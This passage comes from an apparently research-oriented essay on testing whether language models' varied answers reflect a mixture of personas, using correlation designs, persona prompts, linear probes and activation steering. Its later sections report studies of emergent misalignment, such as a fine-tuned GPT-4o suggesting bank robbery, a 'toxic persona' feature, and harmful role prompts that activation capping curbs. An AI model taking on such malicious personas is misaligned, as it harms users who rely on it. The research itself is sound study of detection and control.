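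A mixture of personas would also make the correlation disappear across separate conversations. If the model takes on a persona at random in each conversation, the persona that reports an intention in one is independent of the persona that acts in another. Comparing shared and separate conversations can show whether a model has a lasting tendency, but it can't distinguish priming from a persona that lasts for one conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues also varied the temperature and the system prompt, and either could have created some of the correlations.

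Personas can also fade during long conversations. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned fictional characters to seven models and followed them for over 100 rounds. The models gradually returned to their default behaviour, especially when users asked for help with ordinary tasks. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that models' self-ratings hardly changed over 18 turns, but independent ratings of how strongly the models expressed severe ADHD symptoms fell from 17.5 to 14.0. A persona that arises by chance may fade even sooner than one kept in the prompt, so a test for a mixture of personas should use short conversations.

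### A design with controls

A better experiment could use 24 yes-or-no questions on three traits, such as strictness about rules, willingness to take risks and loyalty to friends. The eight questions on strictness should cover unrelated subjects, for example padded expenses, a forged museum label and a footballer's handball. The researcher should first ask each question repeatedly in separate conversations and keep only those whose answers vary substantially, because a question that always gets the same answer can't correlate with anything.

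The prompt, temperature and model version should then stay the same for about 1,000 conversations. With that sample size, the measured correlation between two unrelated questions has a standard deviation of about 0.03. The 24 questions form 276 pairs, so about 14 would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The researcher can shuffle each question's answers among the conversations and recalculate the correlations many times to see how large they should be if nothing links the answers.

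*Shuffled order.* Tosato and colleagues found that reordering the questions alone could change personality scores a good deal at temperature 0. It is therefore better to use 20 random orders with 50 conversations each, calculate the correlations separately for each order and average them. The researcher can also check whether the correlation between two answers weakens when more questions separate them. It should if each answer mainly affects the next few, but not if a character lasts for the whole conversation.

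*Reverse-worded items.* Half of the questions on each trait should ask whether to report the offence, and half whether to let it go. Let t be a conversation's strictness and a its tendency to say yes. If the two are unrelated and affect every question equally, then the covariances between "Yes" answers are

Same wording: Var(t) + Var(a)

Opposite wording: Var(a) − Var(t)

For example, if these are 0.05 and −0.03, Var(t) is 0.04 and Var(a) is 0.01. Strictness would then account for most of the link between answers, and for as much of it as in case 3.

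*Response style.* Language models have a marked tendency to agree. Sühr and colleagues measured it by comparing a model's agreement with normal and reverse-worded items, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 4 (full agreement with everything). GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) reports that an index of this tendency correlated at 0.44 to 0.64 with a main factor in models' descriptions of themselves. Adding a few questions unrelated to any of the traits would measure the tendency separately.

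Models may also prefer answers that sound respectable. Plisiecki and colleagues found that an item's social desirability helped explain its link to the main dimension on which models differed. Reverse wording doesn't remove this bias, because a model that prefers respectable answers would say yes to reporting fraud and no to ignoring it. Researchers therefore need questions whose two answers are about equally respectable.

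In other conversations, the researcher inserts the first four answers, choosing at random between a strict set and a lenient set, each with two "Yes" and two "No". If the model's later answers on unrelated subjects are stricter after the strict set, it has inferred something about character from the text. As a baseline, the researcher inserts four answers to the unrelated questions, also two "Yes" and two "No".

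Comparing inserted answers with ones the model chose is useful when the model reasons in writing first or when prompts vary, as they do in everyday use. An inserted answer then lacks the reasoning, or the detail in the prompt, that would have led the model to choose it. If the prompt is fixed and every answer is one word, the comparison adds nothing because the text is identical in both cases.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
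|---|---|
| Answers vary but are unrelated, even within a trait | One persona that answers partly at random, or personas that differ only on other questions |
| Answers are related only when questions are close together or on similar subjects | The model carries over words or opinions from its recent answers |
| "Yes" answers go together equally whichever way the questions are worded | A tendency to say yes that differs between conversations |
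| Strict answers go together across unrelated subjects, both wordings and all orders | Conversations express different characters |
| The same pattern, and inserted answers affect later ones as much as chosen answers do | The character takes shape from the answers themselves |
| The same pattern, but inserted answers have much less effect than chosen ones | Written reasoning or differences between prompts carry the character |

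The results may differ from trait to trait. For example, a model's conversations could divide clearly into strict and lenient ones while its answers about risk remained random. Finding a persona mixture on one kind of question therefore wouldn't justify assuming one on another.

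## Whether persona prompts resolve a split into consistent subgroups

A researcher can prompt a model to adopt personas instead of looking for them in correlated answers. The prompt tells the model to answer as a strict manager in some conversations and as an easy-going colleague in others. Even if the strict manager always reports the padded expenses and the easy-going colleague never does, the original 70/30 split may not have come from two such personas. Showing that it did requires evidence about the unprompted answers, which most studies of persona prompts don't collect.

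### Variance within and between personas

Score A as 1 and B as 0, and let p be the overall share of A. If persona k has weight πₖ and chooses A with probability aₖ, the law of total variance divides the variance of the answers into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Σₖ πₖ aₖ(1 − aₖ) + Σₖ πₖ (aₖ − p)²

The first sum is the average variance within personas, and the second is the variance between them. The second sum's share of the total measures how fully a set of personas resolves a split. In case 2, the first sum is zero, so the two personas resolve the split completely. In case 3, the two sums are 0.17 and 0.04, so the persona explains only 19% of the variance.

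Statisticians call this ratio the intraclass correlation:

ICC = between / (between + within)

It also equals the correlation between two answers from the same persona if chance settles each answer separately. That is why the two answers in one conversation had a correlation of 0.19 in case 3.

Estimating the ratio requires several answers per persona and a correction for chance. If each persona gives m answers, the variance of their observed shares of A is the true variance between personas plus 1/m of the variance within them. Suppose a researcher gives the model in case 1 many persona prompts that have no effect, and collects three answers for each. The observed shares will have a variance of about 0.21 / 3 = 0.07, so without the correction, the prompts will seem to explain a third of the variance.

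The ratio also depends on how common each persona is. If the two personas in case 3 had weights of 95% and 5%, differences between the personas would explain only 7% of the variance. In an experiment with persona prompts, the researcher chooses these weights, so the ratio describes the set of prompts and not necessarily the model's unprompted answers.

### The argument from persona prompts

The inference from prompts to a persona mixture has three premises:

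1. Given a persona prompt, the model answers almost the same way every time.
2. The persona that the prompt asks for also appears in conversations without the prompt.
3. Personas of this kind, in some proportion, make up the unprompted split.

The first premise doesn't support the other two, because an instruction can create a preference that the language model never expresses otherwise. In a Bradley–Terry model, a 70/30 split between A and B corresponds to a score gap of 0.85. If a prompt about strictness adds 5 to this gap, the language model will choose A 99.7% of the time, and if a prompt about leniency subtracts 5, it will choose A 1.6% of the time. Both prompted characters are then almost perfectly consistent, even though the unprompted model has a single persona that answers partly at random. The value instructions that Rozen and colleagues used may have worked this way.

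Persona prompts can fail to resolve a split even when it comes from a mixture of personas. If those personas differ in strictness rather than occupation, for example, prompting for a nurse and then for an engineer may produce a 70/30 split both times.

### Whether prompted answers recombine

The other two premises make a prediction that researchers can test. If the unprompted answers are a mixture of the prompted personas, one set of weights wₖ must reproduce the unprompted share of A on every question j:

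P(A on j, no persona) = Σₖ wₖ P(A on j, persona prompt k)

One question cannot test this. Any unprompted share that lies between the shares for two prompts is a weighted average of them. More questions can, as in this invented example:

| Offence | Reports with strict prompt | Reports with lenient prompt | Reports with no persona | Weight on strict persona that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded expenses | 98% | 5% | 70% | 70% |
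| Tax fraud | 95% | 10% | 45% | 41% |
| Plagiarism | 90% | 30% | 95% | None |

No single weighting of the two personas matches the unprompted model's answers to both of the first two questions. No weighting at all matches its answers to the third, because it reports plagiarism more often than either persona does. The unprompted model therefore can't be a mixture of only these two personas.

With enough personas, some set of weights will fit almost any data. A mixture of 100 persona prompts has 99 free weights, which could closely match the answers to 50 questions even if the model isn't mixing those personas. The researcher should therefore use few personas and many questions, estimate the weights from half of the questions, and use them to predict the answers to the other half.

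The weights must reproduce how often answers to different questions occur together, as well as the shares for single questions. If the strict prompt always produces a report and the lenient prompt never does, weights of 70% and 30% match the single-question shares of any model that reports each offence 70% of the time, including one with a single persona whose answers are unrelated.

Finally, the persona prompts have to predict answers to the remaining questions better than other prompts do. If weights on ten rewordings of "You are a helpful assistant", or on ten irrelevant lines such as "You own a blue bicycle", predict those answers equally well, the characters described in the persona prompts do not explain the success.

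Passing all these tests would be fairly strong evidence that the model is a mixture of the prompted personas. A failure would be harder to interpret, because prompts may exaggerate personas that are milder without them. In case 3, the unprompted personas report with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. If prompting produced 0.99 and 0.05 instead, the weights that best fit one question would predict two reports in 68% of conversations. The true rate is 53%, so the test would wrongly reject the mixture.

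### Demographic prompts on survey questions

Most of the evidence on the first premise comes from researchers who want to use language models in place of survey respondents. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) described 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Each description listed 31 facts: the person's country, nine details such as age and income, and the person's ratings of 21 values. The models then answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, politics and religion, each in a separate conversation.

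A regression on the 31 facts explained 70% of the variance in Gemini's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's, but only 19% in the answers of the people described. The researchers also asked GPT-5-mini the same questions three times for 1,000 of the personas. The variation between runs was 12% as large as the variation that the facts left unexplained in people. Based on the paper's figures, this is roughly 16% of the variance in GPT-5-mini's own answers, which implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.84. Most of the variation in the model's answers therefore comes from differences between the prompts rather than from chance.

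Much of this consistency comes from prompts that nearly state the answer. On worry about climate change, a single line about how much the person cares for nature accounted for 70% of what the regression could predict in GPT-5-mini's answers. Without the values, country and the nine personal details account for only about 19% of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers and 35% in Gemini's. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential line for each question, the line that had ranked second became the most influential on 13 of 15 questions. So the characters seem to depend heavily on which facts the prompt mentions.

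*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) also suggests that chance adds little once a prompt has fixed the persona. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3 left the spread of answers across personas at about half the human standard deviation. But a model may give near-unanimous answers for a group without representing that group as unanimous. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models capture a group's opinions more accurately when they describe the whole distribution than when researchers add up single answers.

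Many studies can't separate the effects of a persona from chance. For example, *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) includes a useful control, the same prompt without the demographic details, but collects only one answer per persona and question.

### A partial recombination test

The closest thing to a recombination test is an experiment by Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*. They asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1, all now several generations old, two questions from a 2020 US election survey, one on abortion law and one on policy towards unauthorised immigrants. They prompted the models with all 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion that occurred in the survey. They calculated each persona's answer shares from the models' token probabilities rather than by sampling answers.

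On abortion, GPT-4 put more than 95% of its probability on one answer in 80% of the subgroups. In the human survey, more than 95% of respondents chose the same answer in 40% of the subgroups. That figure is probably too high, because the survey had only about 16 people per subgroup and a subgroup of one is always unanimous. Smaller models were less consistent than GPT-4. Llama 3.1 8B put more than 95% on one answer in 30% of the subgroups.

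Li, Li and Qiu then averaged the answers of the 395 personas, weighting each by its share of the population, and compared the result with the model's answer without a persona. Without a persona, GPT-4 and the largest Llama model mostly answered that abortion should always be a woman's choice. The weighted average mostly favoured allowing it only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. Personas defined only by sex, race and education still gave the first answer, so the answer changed when the prompt also included religion.

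This rules out a mixture of these personas in proportion to the US population. It doesn't rule out other proportions, because the researchers took the weights from the survey rather than fitting them. A model that mostly expressed secular personas by default might produce this pattern. But weights that fit a single question would have been too easy to find, and the second question, on immigration, could not have tested them. The larger models gave almost every subgroup the same answer on immigration, so any weights would have reproduced it. Li, Li and Qiu warn that agreement of this kind can be misleading.

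Another suggested use of the subgroups is to make a model's answers more varied. When GPT-4 had to answer simply as a man, it gave nearly the same answer to the abortion question every time, but averaging over more detailed male personas produced a split. By the law of total variance, the variance of a mixture's answers is at least the variance between its personas' average answers. If the combined subgroups split and the simpler prompt doesn't, the simpler prompt's answers can't come from a mixture of those subgroups in those proportions, so the detailed prompts created the disagreement.

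The researchers explain the uniform answers without assuming a persona with firm opinions. Suppose 70% of a group believes A, the rest believe B, and a model is rewarded when its answer matches a random member's. Always answering A succeeds 70% of the time, while answering A in 70% of runs and B in the rest succeeds only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. This argument fits training that rewards a single best answer, but it fits ordinary text prediction less well, because the usual measure of error there is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real shares.

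### Assigned traits and everything else

A persona, as used here, has to answer consistently across many questions, including ones its description doesn't cover. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight models played 1,144 invented people, each with 26 attributes, including political ideology and high, neutral or low levels of personality traits. The models filled in a personality questionnaire, rated 131 ethical scenarios and introduced themselves three times.

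On personality, the most faithful model, Qwen3-32B, separated people with high and low levels of a trait by an average of 13.7 standard deviations. Personality researchers already call a difference of 2 huge. For two groups of equal size that differ by d standard deviations, the share of variance between the groups is

d² / (d² + 4)

A difference of 2 corresponds to 50% of the variance explained, and a difference of 13.7 to 98%. The assigned level therefore explains nearly all the variance across these two groups, but the prompt had told the model the level. On the ethical scenarios, where the prompt gave no direct instruction of this kind, political ideology explained 0.2% of the variance in the same model's ratings and no more than 0.5% for any model.

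That low figure doesn't mean the rest was chance, because the other 25 attributes may have mattered, or the model may have treated ideology as irrelevant to those scenarios. Xiao and colleagues use the term "persona collapse" for the broader problem of personas with very different descriptions giving similar answers. In Qwen3-4B, all 1,144 personas gave the same rating on 17 of the 131 scenarios.

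The only intraclass correlation reported is for the self-introductions, based on seven features of the language. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.51 across models, so in every model about half or more of the variation was between introductions by the same persona. Qwen3-4B had the highest value and also wrote the most formulaic introductions. These figures describe a persona's writing and can't be applied to its choices, because a persona could vary its wording freely and still always report a colleague.

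Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, used entropy to measure how consistently personas expressed a trait across questionnaires, essays, social media posts and chats. Entropy is 0 if a persona always expresses the same trait and 1 if it is evenly divided between the possible traits. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.07 for happiness when the prompt assigned a happy or sad persona, and 0.40 for political stance when the prompt assigned a stance. When the prompt assigned only happiness or sadness, the score for political stance was 0.79, so making the persona's mood consistent did not settle its politics. The 0.79 is partly due to text with no clear political stance, which the study counted as evenly divided.

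Other research shows that personas leave recognisable traces in text. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) had five models play 43 characters on a simulated social network. A simple classifier based on words and letter sequences identified the character behind a post 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance. It identified the model 92% of the time. The prompts contained up to five earlier posts by each character, so the classifier may have relied partly on topics and phrases that the models picked up from those posts. As with the self-introductions, the test covered writing rather than choices.

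These results support the first premise for traits that the prompt names or strongly implies. The evidence is much weaker for other traits. None of these experiments tested whether the same characters appear without a prompt.

### Separating the persona from its wording

A persona prompt also changes the wording of the input, which can affect answers by itself. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) was an early study that controlled for this. It compared 162 personas, such as "gay person", "dentist" and "Fidel Castro", with 30 versions of "helpful assistant" across seven models. The personas produced more varied behaviour than the controls on every test, and the control results mostly stayed close to those with no persona.

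Both the content and the wording of a persona therefore matter. On seven attitudes, such as altruism and traditionalism, the 162 personas had a statistically significant effect in 44 of 49 combinations of model and attitude. The 30 versions of "helpful assistant" had a significant effect in 35 of the 49. Labels for closely related groups could also produce very different behaviour. Gemma 7B refused to answer 29% of the time with the persona "black person" and 3% of the time with "african-american person".

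The models always gave their most probable answer, so the study couldn't measure randomness within a persona. This setting can also make small effects look large. If one prompt gives answer A a probability of 0.52 and another gives it 0.48, the two personas will appear to disagree completely.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common formats for conveying the same persona, including a direct instruction, an interview and a name such as "Ms. Garcia". *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) points out that a name meant to convey gender can also suggest age or race, and holds those constant while varying gender.

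*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) is a good model for separating these effects, although its personas did not make the decisions. Priest told two language models to each rewrite consumer complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, combining age, education, social class and type of area, without changing the facts. A third model, Jev, then gave probabilities for three outcomes, from no action to a payment. Priest had Jev score each text with the options in all six orders, and score 1,000 identical texts again to measure how much the results varied by chance.

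The variance in Jev's probability of a payment, among versions of the same complaint, divided as follows:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Persona effects that appeared with both rewriting models | 1.6% |
| Which model rewrote the complaint | 47% |
| Differences specific to one complaint, persona and rewriting model | 39% |
| Order of the options and chance | 12% |

The 39% comes mostly from paraphrasing, though it could include persona effects that the two rewriting models conveyed differently. With only one rewriting model, Priest could not have separated the 39% from genuine persona effects, and the 47% would not have appeared. Personas would then have seemed to explain about three-quarters of the remaining variance.

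The same design would work for personas that make the choices. Several people would independently write descriptions of each persona, and the researcher would run every combination of description, question and option order about 20 times. Differences between runs of the same combination would measure chance, and differences between descriptions of the same persona would measure the effect of wording. Only differences between personas that recurred across independent descriptions would count towards resolving the split. Runs with no persona would provide the data for the recombination test.

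### Letting the model describe itself

A researcher can avoid choosing the personas by having the model invent them. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) collected about 10,000 life stories by having base models continue a text that began with the question "Tell me about yourself". They placed each story before a set of survey questions. Because a story may not fix every trait, they asked the model for details such as age and income several times per story and recorded how often each answer came up.

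Moon and colleagues wanted to imitate the US public, so they selected stories to match its demographics. For studying a split, it would be better to keep the stories exactly as the model produced them. If b stands for a story, then

P(A after a story) = Σ_b P(b) P(A | b)

Here the weights are how often the model writes each story, so the recombination test can't fail for conversations that begin this way. The researcher would still need to measure how much of the variance lies between stories, by keeping each story fixed, asking about the padded expenses 20 times and calculating the intraclass correlation. A value near 1 would mean that the story determines the answer, and a value near 0 would mean that the split remains whichever persona is speaking. Repeating this with unrelated questions would show whether a story that leads to strict answers about expenses also leads to strict answers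 about plagiarism.

The result would apply only to conversations that open with a life story, since that opening may change which characters appear. The method may also be hard to use with chatbots. Moon and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions gave short, evasive and vague accounts of themselves, so their stories would differ little from one another.

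## Signs of a persona in a model's internal activations

A persona prompt or a life story can change which character a language model expresses, but it also adds text that may influence the answers directly. Researchers with access to a model's internal states can instead look for signs of a character while the model answers an ordinary prompt.

### Activations, probes and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it has a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. The next layer updates each list using the lists for that token and earlier ones. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern in which some numbers rise and others fall.

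A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the activations x₁, x₂, … to predict something:

Prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

To build a probe for strictness, a researcher could collect a model's activations on texts by strict and lenient characters, have an algorithm find the weighted sum of activations that best separates the two groups, and test it on new texts. The weights form a direction, and the sum measures how far the activations lie along it. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about strictness, though the model may not use that information when it answers.

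Steering tests whether a direction can affect the answers. While the model is running, software adds a multiple of the direction d to the activations at one or more layers:

x → x + c × d

The direction for strictness can be a probe's weights, or the average activations for strict texts minus the average for lenient ones. If adding larger multiples of this direction to the model's activations makes its answers stricter, and adding the same multiples of a random direction of the same length does not, the direction has a causal effect on strictness.

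### Why the prompt alone cannot reveal the persona

Repeated runs of one prompt share the same activations until the model samples its first token, apart from tiny numerical errors. If a model reports the padded expenses in 70 of 100 runs, a probe on the last token of the prompt gives the same reading in all 100. That reading might show that the model will probably report them, or even that the chance is about 0.7, but it can't predict in which 30 runs the model won't.

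*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the numerical errors mainly to changes in server load, which affect how many requests the server processes together.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) measures activations at the final prompt token because the model's reply can't have influenced them there, which makes them suitable for comparing prompts. Comparing runs of one prompt requires measuring activations later, after the model has written some reasoning or an earlier answer that differs between runs.

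### Predicting a run after it has started

In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave four reasoning models prompts with two possible outcomes, such as complying with a harmful request or refusing it, and sampled ten responses to each. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both outcomes.

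They then cut each response off after every sentence and had the model complete it ten more times, to estimate how likely each outcome still was. In one example, the model complied 70% of the time when the first sentence of its reasoning started with "Okay, so I need to", and 40% when it started with "Alright, so I need to".

Linear probes on the activations at the end of each sentence predicted the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy. These figures pool many prompts, so a probe could score well just by recognising prompts that usually lead to refusal. Another of their experiments gives better evidence of differences between runs. At each step, software generated several candidate sentences and used a probe's predictions to keep the one most, or least, likely to lead to a given behaviour. All the candidates followed the same text, so the probe had to distinguish between possible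 continuations of one run. In an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, selecting for short-sighted choices about rewards raised their share from 46% to 89%, and selecting against them cut it to 5%.

Probes trained only on finished answers were much worse at predicting the model's behaviour from early in its reasoning. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent behaviour already in the text differently from behaviour still to come. A direction that detects strictness in existing text may therefore not predict that the model will give a strict answer.

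The experiments treated each behaviour separately, so they don't show whether anything like a persona was forming. There would be more reason to suspect one if the same opening that made a model more compliant also made it more flattering in answers on other subjects.

### A preference vector shared by seven personas

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, investigated whether different personas share an internal representation of their preferences. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B repeatedly chose which of two tasks to carry out, from a set of 6,000 that included mathematics problems, everyday requests and harmful ones. The researchers used these choices to fit a utility to each task, as in *Utility Engineering*.

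They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activations at the token that ends the user's message. They used 4,000 tasks for training, 1,000 for adjusting the method and 1,000 for testing. On held-out tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. They call the probe's direction the preference vector.

To steer Gemma, they added the vector to the activations for one task's tokens and subtracted it from the activations for the other task's tokens. The chance of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 with the strongest negative steering to about 0.99 with the strongest positive. Steering with a random direction had no effect. They chose the range of steering strengths after seeing the results, but an effect this large hardly depends on that choice.

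After testing the model as the default Assistant, the researchers repeated the measurements on Gemma with six persona prompts, which described a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, a cruel villain and an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences. When they applied the Assistant's probe to Gemma's activations as the villain, its predictions correlated with the villain's utilities at +0.243. A probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences should have produced a negative correlation, because the villain's utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146.

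A correlation of 0.243 explains only about 6% of the variance, but the other personas showed the same pattern. In all 42 combinations of one persona's probe with another persona's activations, the probe predicted better than expected from the similarity between the two personas' utilities. Steering with the Assistant's vector also moved the six prompted personas' choices from about 0.05 to about 0.95 on average.

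In another test, they inserted replies that carried out harmful and harmless versions of the same request. The probe's score was 4.52 lower for the harmful version when Gemma was the Assistant, and 1.15 higher when it was the villain. A comparison probe that used a separate model's encoding of the same conversations scored the harmful version lower in both cases. The reversal therefore seems to depend on how Gemma processes the text as the villain, not just on what the text contains.

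If personas share a preference vector, it shows how much the current persona favours an option, but not which persona that is. In a mixture, a strict persona would score reporting a colleague highly and a lenient one would score keeping quiet highly, but the same vector could steer both. Successful steering is therefore compatible with either a mixture or a single persona. The results do count against a mixture in Gemma in which every persona has an entirely separate system of preferences.

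Personas only partly share a representation of preferences. When Gilg and colleagues applied one prompted persona's probe to another's activations, its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the persona it came from and at only 0.43 with those of the persona it was applied to. They also trained Qwen to be a sadist, rather than prompting it. Probes hardly transferred between the sadist and the Assistant, with correlations of −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Probes may also transfer poorly between the personas in an unprompted mixture, because those personas would come from training too. However, the probe for the standard Llama 3.1 8B did transfer to eleven versions trained to have particular characters.

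The causal results are also limited. In a small pilot on Qwen, steering shifted choices by only about 6 percentage points. Removing the preference vector from Gemma's activations left 98–99% of its choices unchanged, so the vector can control choices without being necessary for them.

Gemma also seems to form a choice before it writes anything. The researchers showed it the same two tasks in opposite orders and copied the activations at the end of the user's message from one run into the other. This reversed its choice in 57% of cases. The experiment worked because the two prompts differed, since repeating one prompt would give the same activations, and the same leaning, every time.

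### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for directions that distinguish personas from one another, whereas the preference vector concerns what a persona likes. They told three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. For each role, they combined five prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses. They kept the responses in which the model took on the role and averaged the activations over them.

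They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, covered 70% of the variation between roles. In all three models, the main direction had fantastical or theatrical characters at one end, and evaluators and analysts at the other, close to the default Assistant. They defined a similar direction more simply:

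Assistant Axis = average activations as the Assistant − average activations across the roles

To test it, they steered the models along the axis. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to claim to be someone else. When Qwen was prompted to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally said it was a language model. After steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant made models less likely to follow prompts that assigned them a harmful character.

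They also tried a gentler method, activation capping, on Qwen and Llama. It changes the activations h only when their projection on the axis v, written ⟨h, v⟩, falls below a threshold τ:

h → h + v × max(τ − ⟨h, v⟩, 0)

This reduced harmful responses to such prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability. These experiments give fairly good evidence that steering can change which character answers, at least when the prompt has already suggested one.

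The evidence that a model settles into a position on the axis and stays there is weaker. Lu and colleagues had the models talk to simulated users for up to 15 turns. Conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI moved the models away from the Assistant. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variance in the model's position but only 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. Lasting differences between conversations could still explain some of the remaining variance.

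In another experiment, the model's position during its first reply correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it gave harmful answers in the next turn. A role prompt was present throughout and could have caused both, so the correlation may not reflect a persona carrying over from one answer to the next.

The data behind the axis can't show whether there is a mixture, because the researchers ran each combination of prompt and question only once. The axis may also miss relevant differences between personas. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, although the demon gave more harmful answers. A strict Assistant and a lenient one could also have the same position on the axis.

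### Persona features in misaligned models

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied personas that came from training. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice in one area and found that it became malicious in others. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

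To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each set of activations down into a combination of a few directions, or features, from a dictionary of 2.1 million. Only 64 features were active on any one token. They compared each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after the training on bad advice, and selected the 1,000 that had increased most. They then steered GPT-4o with each of these and identified the ten that most strongly controlled its malicious behaviour.

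The strongest of the ten features, named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations made such answers rarer. The increase in its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, and different training data activated different combinations of features, so the change was more complex than a switch to a single villainous persona.

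Wang and colleagues averaged each feature's activity over tokens and prompts, and compared whole models instead of individual runs. These averages can't distinguish a feature that rises by 1 unit in every run from one that rises by 5 in a fifth of runs and not at all in the rest. The second pattern would suggest a mixture, with the toxic persona present in only some conversations.

They also found that models trained by trial and error to give incorrect answers sometimes mentioned another character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona". This reasoning can vary from run to run, so it could show a different persona in each.

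### What steering changes

Steering might make a different persona more common, or it might change how strongly one persona prefers an option. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, favour the first interpretation. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements, some of them typical of a psychopath or a narcissist. They varied the steering strength m and the number N of earlier answers in the prompt that matched the persona, up to 128. Their formula for the persona is

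Log-odds = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

where b is the model's initial leaning and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the persona's prior probability, and the earlier answers as evidence for it.

But they assume that the probability of a matching answer equals the probability of the persona. A single persona could produce the same curve. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of an answer are the gap between two scores, so steering that adds a × m to the gap gives the same formula without any change of persona. The excellent fit therefore doesn't favour either interpretation.

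In an invented example, a model reports padded expenses in 70% of conversations and a footballer's handball in 30%. These rates could come from a single persona with those chances of reporting each, or from an equal mixture of two personas: a strict one that reports the expenses 90% of the time and the handball 60%, and a lenient one that reports the expenses 50% of the time and never reports the handball.

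| Effect of steering | Reports expenses | Reports handball |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 70% | 30% |
| Doubles the single persona's score gaps | 84% | 16% |
| Adds 1 to the single persona's score for reporting | 86% | 54% |
| Raises the strict persona's weight from 50% to 90% | 86% | 54% |

Separating the options more sharply exaggerates the persona's existing preferences, so the handball question reveals this effect. The last two rows are identical, so answers from separate conversations can't distinguish a stricter persona from a more common one. Asking both questions in the same conversation would let a researcher fit latent classes to the paired answers. If steering changes which persona appears, the answer probabilities within each class should stay the same while the class weights change.

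Two transcripts from Gilg and colleagues are hard to classify. Given the villain prompt without steering, Gemma refused to play the part and called itself a harmless AI assistant, but when they added the preference vector, it answered as the villain. They describe this as amplifying the active persona, but it could equally be a switch from one character to another. The size of the effect doesn't settle the matter either. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that models were easier to steer at tokens where they were less certain, which would be true whether they were undecided between personas or between answers.

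### An experiment on unprompted runs

None of these studies projected activations from many runs of one unprompted conversation onto persona directions to see whether the runs formed groups. A researcher could do this with an open-weight model.

The directions should come from separate data, such as responses to several differently worded prompts for strict and lenient characters. Because prompted and trained personas may differ internally, it would also be worth training probes on unprompted conversations to predict whether later answers will be strict, and using different conversations for the test.

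The researcher would then start about 2,000 conversations with the same question about padded expenses and have the model explain its answer in a few sentences. One-letter answers would not work because they would allow only two texts, A and B, so the activations afterwards could have only two values. Those values would form two perfect clusters even if a single persona answered at random.

After the explanation, the user would send the same short message in every conversation. The researcher would measure the activations at the end of that message, so that the latest words are always identical, then project them onto the strictness direction and check whether the distribution has one peak or two. Conversations in which the model reported the colleague need a separate analysis from those in which it didn't, because their texts differ. If the model behaves as in case 3, the conversations in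 which it reported the colleague should form a strict peak and a smaller lenient one. A single peak would not rule out a mixture, since the chosen direction might miss the difference between the personas.

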